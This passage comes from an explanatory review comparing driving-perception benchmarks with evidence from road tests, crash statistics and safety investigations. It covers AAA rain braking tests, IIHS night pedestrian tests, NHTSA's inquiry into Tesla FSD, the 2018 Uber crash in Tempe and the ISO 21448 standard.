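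On video, the observer also raised an alarm in 84 of 180 normal cases. With a new five-second window every two seconds, as in the test, that rate would mean a false alarm about every four seconds of normal driving. Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms in a row, but that would delay warnings further. If a hazard appears just after one window ends, it may be two seconds before the next window ends. Processing brings the delay to about 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. The timings come from a powerful desktop graphics card, and the team has yet to test the observer in a vehicle.

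### Location, extent and repeatable grading

Questions can cover dangers that segmentation scores leave out. If a bus hides the pavement, a network can label every pixel correctly and get a perfect score, although a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind the bus. Asking what the driver should do can test whether a model recognizes that risk. Paired questions can also test whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the evidence, which mIoU doesn't measure.

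Question-and-answer tests lose spatial detail. "There is a pedestrian ahead" is correct whether the pedestrian is 10 or 60 metres away, and "the road is covered in snow" doesn't show where the road ends. Nguyen and colleagues recover some of this detail by also requiring boxes around the evidence, with an IoU of at least 0.5. Gemma-4-12B passed both versions of a question and located all the evidence in only 21.6% of cases. However, a box shifted sideways by a third of its width still passes, and boxes are little use for tracing the edge of a snow-covered road.

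Multiple-choice grading is repeatable, but the answers are easier to guess than open ones, which need a judge. DriveBench used GPT-3.5-turbo as its judge, and if OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, nobody will be able to reproduce the grades exactly. By contrast, anyone with a network's output for the Cityscapes validation images can still compute the same mIoU as in 2016.

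## Evidence from road tests, crashes and safety investigations

Benchmarks mostly score research networks on stored images, so they can't show whether a car on sale would stop in time. Evidence about that comes from track tests, crash records and investigations of single crashes. A collision may involve a failure of perception, meaning that the car didn't recognise an object, but the car may also have predicted the object's movement wrongly, braked too late, or depended on a driver who wasn't watching.

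### Automatic braking in simulated rain

*Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect an imminent collision. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested it on a closed course by driving cars toward a stopped vehicle in simulated moderate to heavy rain. At 25 mph (40 km/h), 17% of the runs ended in a collision, according to the press release reprinted in Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021). FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather* reports a collision rate of 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h), and says that rain had a greater effect than AAA's simulated bugs and dirt.

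The higher rate at 35 mph could have occurred even if the sensors worked equally well at both speeds. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, braking on dry asphalt takes about 9 metres from 25 mph and 17 metres from 35 mph, excluding reaction time. If rain delayed recognition until the car was 12 metres from the obstacle, the car would stop in time from 25 mph but crash from 35 mph. Because the effect of the same loss of vision depends on speed, there is unlikely to be a simple conversion from benchmark points to crashes.

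Cars also hit obstacles when it isn't raining. AAA (2024) compared cars by model year and speed, not weather. According to its summary, 2024 models were nearly twice as likely as 2017 and 2018 models to avoid a forward collision at 12, 25 and 35 mph. The older cars must have crashed in about half of the runs or more, since no car can avoid more than 100% of collisions. Some of the collisions in the rain test might therefore have happened in dry conditions too, and only dry runs with the same cars can show how many.

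### Night tests with dummy pedestrians

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, began rating pedestrian braking at night in 2022. In the tests described by Autoblog (2022), an adult dummy either crosses the road while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph, or moves along it while the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph. The testers repeat the runs with low and high beams.

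In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, most cars with the second-best rating, "advanced", avoided the dummy in both crossing tests and the slower parallel test with high beams, but most struggled in the same tests with low beams. None avoided the dummy at 37 mph. The cars that received no credit barely slowed, or didn't slow at all, in several tests with either beam.

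The comparison between high and low beams is better controlled than most of the benchmark comparisons, because only the light changes while the car, its brakes, the dummy and the speed stay the same. If a car stops with high beams but hits the dummy with low beams, by far the most likely reason is that it recognized the dummy late or not at all. This fits the results on ACDC, where night was the hardest condition for nearly every network.

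In an earlier IIHS track test of eight vehicles, good headlights couldn't make up for poor street lighting, and cars with radar identified pedestrians no better than cars with only cameras (Streetsblog USA, 2022). The radar result was unexpected because radar doesn't depend on light. But the eight cars differed in much more than their sensors, so the test can't rule out that radar helps when everything else is equal.

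### Crashes with pedestrians, by lighting

IIHS compared the rates of police-reported pedestrian crashes for cars with and without AEB to see whether it prevents real crashes. The overall result comes from IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the breakdown by lighting from IIHS's petition to the US government (2022), and the result for fast roads from a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP).

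| Conditions | Pedestrian crash rate with AEB, compared with cars without it |
|---|---|
| All | 27% lower |
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dark with some lighting, or dawn and dusk | 33% lower |
| Dark without lighting | No difference found |
| 50 mph or more | No difference found |

The overall figure hides AEB's failure in the dark, just as an average benchmark score hides a failure in fog. According to IIHS, only 14% of pedestrian crashes happen on dark, unlit roads. If AEB prevents none of these crashes and about 32.5% of the rest, the overall reduction should be 28%, close to the measured 27%. But dark, unlit roads account for 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes. If AEB prevented the same share of fatal crashes elsewhere, it would prevent only 21% of all fatal ones. Even that estimate is probably too high, because many fatal crashes happen on fast roads.

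Speed could also explain why the study found no benefit in the dark. Roads without street lamps are often country roads with high speed limits, and the study found no benefit on fast roads either. It is hard to separate the effects of darkness and speed using crash records alone. In the track tests, however, many cars had trouble with low beams even at 12 and 25 mph. Darkness therefore seems to be a cause in its own right, though how much of the missing benefit it explains is unknown.

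In *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), IIHS concluded from its results that such a system should be a legal requirement. Those results are for cars built in 2022 or earlier. AAA's comparison suggests that newer cars brake better in general, but AAA didn't test them with pedestrians at night.

### The inquiry into Tesla

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, steers and brakes the car, but the driver must keep watching the road. The software has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. In October 2024 the US safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, citing four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which must precede any recall, according to the trade news site Just Auto.

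NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto reports two injury crashes in addition to the fatal one. However, NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person, so the fatal crash is probably one of the two. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents.

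The alleged defect is in Tesla's *degradation detection system*, rather than in poor vision as such. The system should recognise when conditions have made the camera images too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it didn't recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

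The software missed a vehicle and also failed to detect that its view was bad. ACDC's uncertainty score and BRAVO's confidence measures are aimed at the second problem, which ordinary mIoU doesn't measure. Supervision failed too, since the driver was supposed to intervene and didn't. But a driver who gets no warning until the last moment has little chance to make up for the software's failure unless already watching closely.

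Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the detection update or which cars had it.

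These crashes are good evidence of how a camera-based system can fail in glare or dust, because investigators can examine what the software detected. We can't estimate how often it fails from them, because NHTSA selected them for their poor visibility and nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in such conditions. The count may also be too low, since Tesla said gaps in its data kept it from identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

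### What the regulator asked for

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them amount to a hazard-aware test of a production system. NHTSA asked for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility, it asked how many training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust, and how many right and wrong decisions the software made. It also asked for ten random training examples of each condition that triggers a warning.

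NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real obstacles. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A segmentation score would not reflect the changes to braking or the alert, but both could affect whether a driver reacts in time.

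NHTSA defines reduced visibility more narrowly than WildDash defines visual hazards. It counts only conditions that the car cannot overcome, and notes that wipers may be enough for ordinary rain and headlights for darkness. In the IIHS tests, many pedestrian braking systems of 2022 failed in the dark with the headlights on, which gives reason to doubt that headlights are enough, at least for those systems.

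The request also quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk replies to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sun by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such a statement may supervise the system less closely in fog.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes and photon counting. The answers on detection distances and training data were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a recall or of an end to the inquiry.

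### Tesla's own safety figures

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15, claiming that it handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company hasn't defined the critical interventions behind this figure or said what it compared version 15 with. Tesla also reports 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against 660,164 for the average US driver, a ratio of about nine. The ratio is only about three compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited any of these numbers.

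Even if Tesla's figures are right, they are weak evidence of how FSD handles visual hazards. Ordinary driving makes up most of the miles in the average, and drivers can switch FSD off in fog. The crash count also depends on the time window. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's request covers the last 15 seconds. If FSD steered into thick dust and the driver took control eight seconds before impact, the crash would fall within NHTSA's request but not be in Tesla's count.

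### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs what the car's driving software did.

The car's radar detected her in the dark 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at roughly 70 km/h and was then about 110 metres away. By the formula above, it needed only about 46 metres to stop on dry asphalt, including the distance covered during a one-second reaction time.

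The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was in control.

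The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

Perception was only partly at fault. Under the scoring used for Lost and Found, a detector of unknown obstacles would have received credit for finding the pedestrian. A single-image benchmark would have counted some wrong labels, but not the loss of her track each time the label changed, which contributed heavily to the crash. Better segmentation at night might have helped by giving her a stable label, but a system that braked for any solid object in its path could have worked without one.

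### ISO 21448 and triggering conditions

The evidence doesn't point to a broken part in any of these cases. The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers this kind of hazard, which arises when every component works as designed but the design or its performance isn't good enough for the situation. It was published in 2022 and replaced the 2019 guideline that Zendel and colleagues cite. A camera that fails because of a loose cable falls under ISO 26262 instead.

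A *triggering condition* is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. For example, low sun may be the triggering condition, the network's inability to detect a car ahead in the glare is the underlying weakness, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

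The WildDash 2 paper treats visual hazards as the same thing as triggering events, an older name for triggering conditions, which is convenient but imprecise. If glare causes a network to label the top of a building as sky, the mIoU falls but the car still drives correctly, so the glare hasn't triggered anything dangerous. Triggering conditions can also be driving hazards in clear view, such as a cyclist who swerves.

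ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to look systematically for triggering conditions, test the system in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones, for instance through long road trials or randomised simulation. They must also set criteria for how much risk may remain and show that the system meets them. The standard sets no minimum mIoU, PQ or other benchmark score. A developer could use WildDash results as part of the evidence on known hazards, but would still have to argue why a given score is good enough for the vehicle.

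### From benchmark scores to crashes

None of the benchmark studies described so far tests whether vehicles crash less often when their networks score better on hazards. The benchmark and road results therefore match only in which conditions cause trouble, namely darkness, rain and glare. It is unknown how many crashes a ten-point gain in fog would prevent.

It would take a very long time to learn from crash records alone how safely a system drives in fog or strong glare. Suppose FSD has one major collision per six million miles, as Tesla claims, and drives 1% of its miles in those conditions (an invented share). If the conditions didn't raise the risk, FSD would have to drive 60 billion miles in total to have 100 such collisions in them. If they raised it tenfold, it would have to drive six billion. Comparing two software versions would require that distance for each.

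Track tests could show sooner whether a better benchmark score goes with earlier braking. A carmaker could run several versions of its production network on images graded by hazard, drive cars with the same versions towards a dummy in artificial fog or with low beams, and compare the scores with the distances at which the cars start to brake. The detection distances that NHTSA has requested from Tesla would supply part of this comparison for one manufacturer, if they become public.
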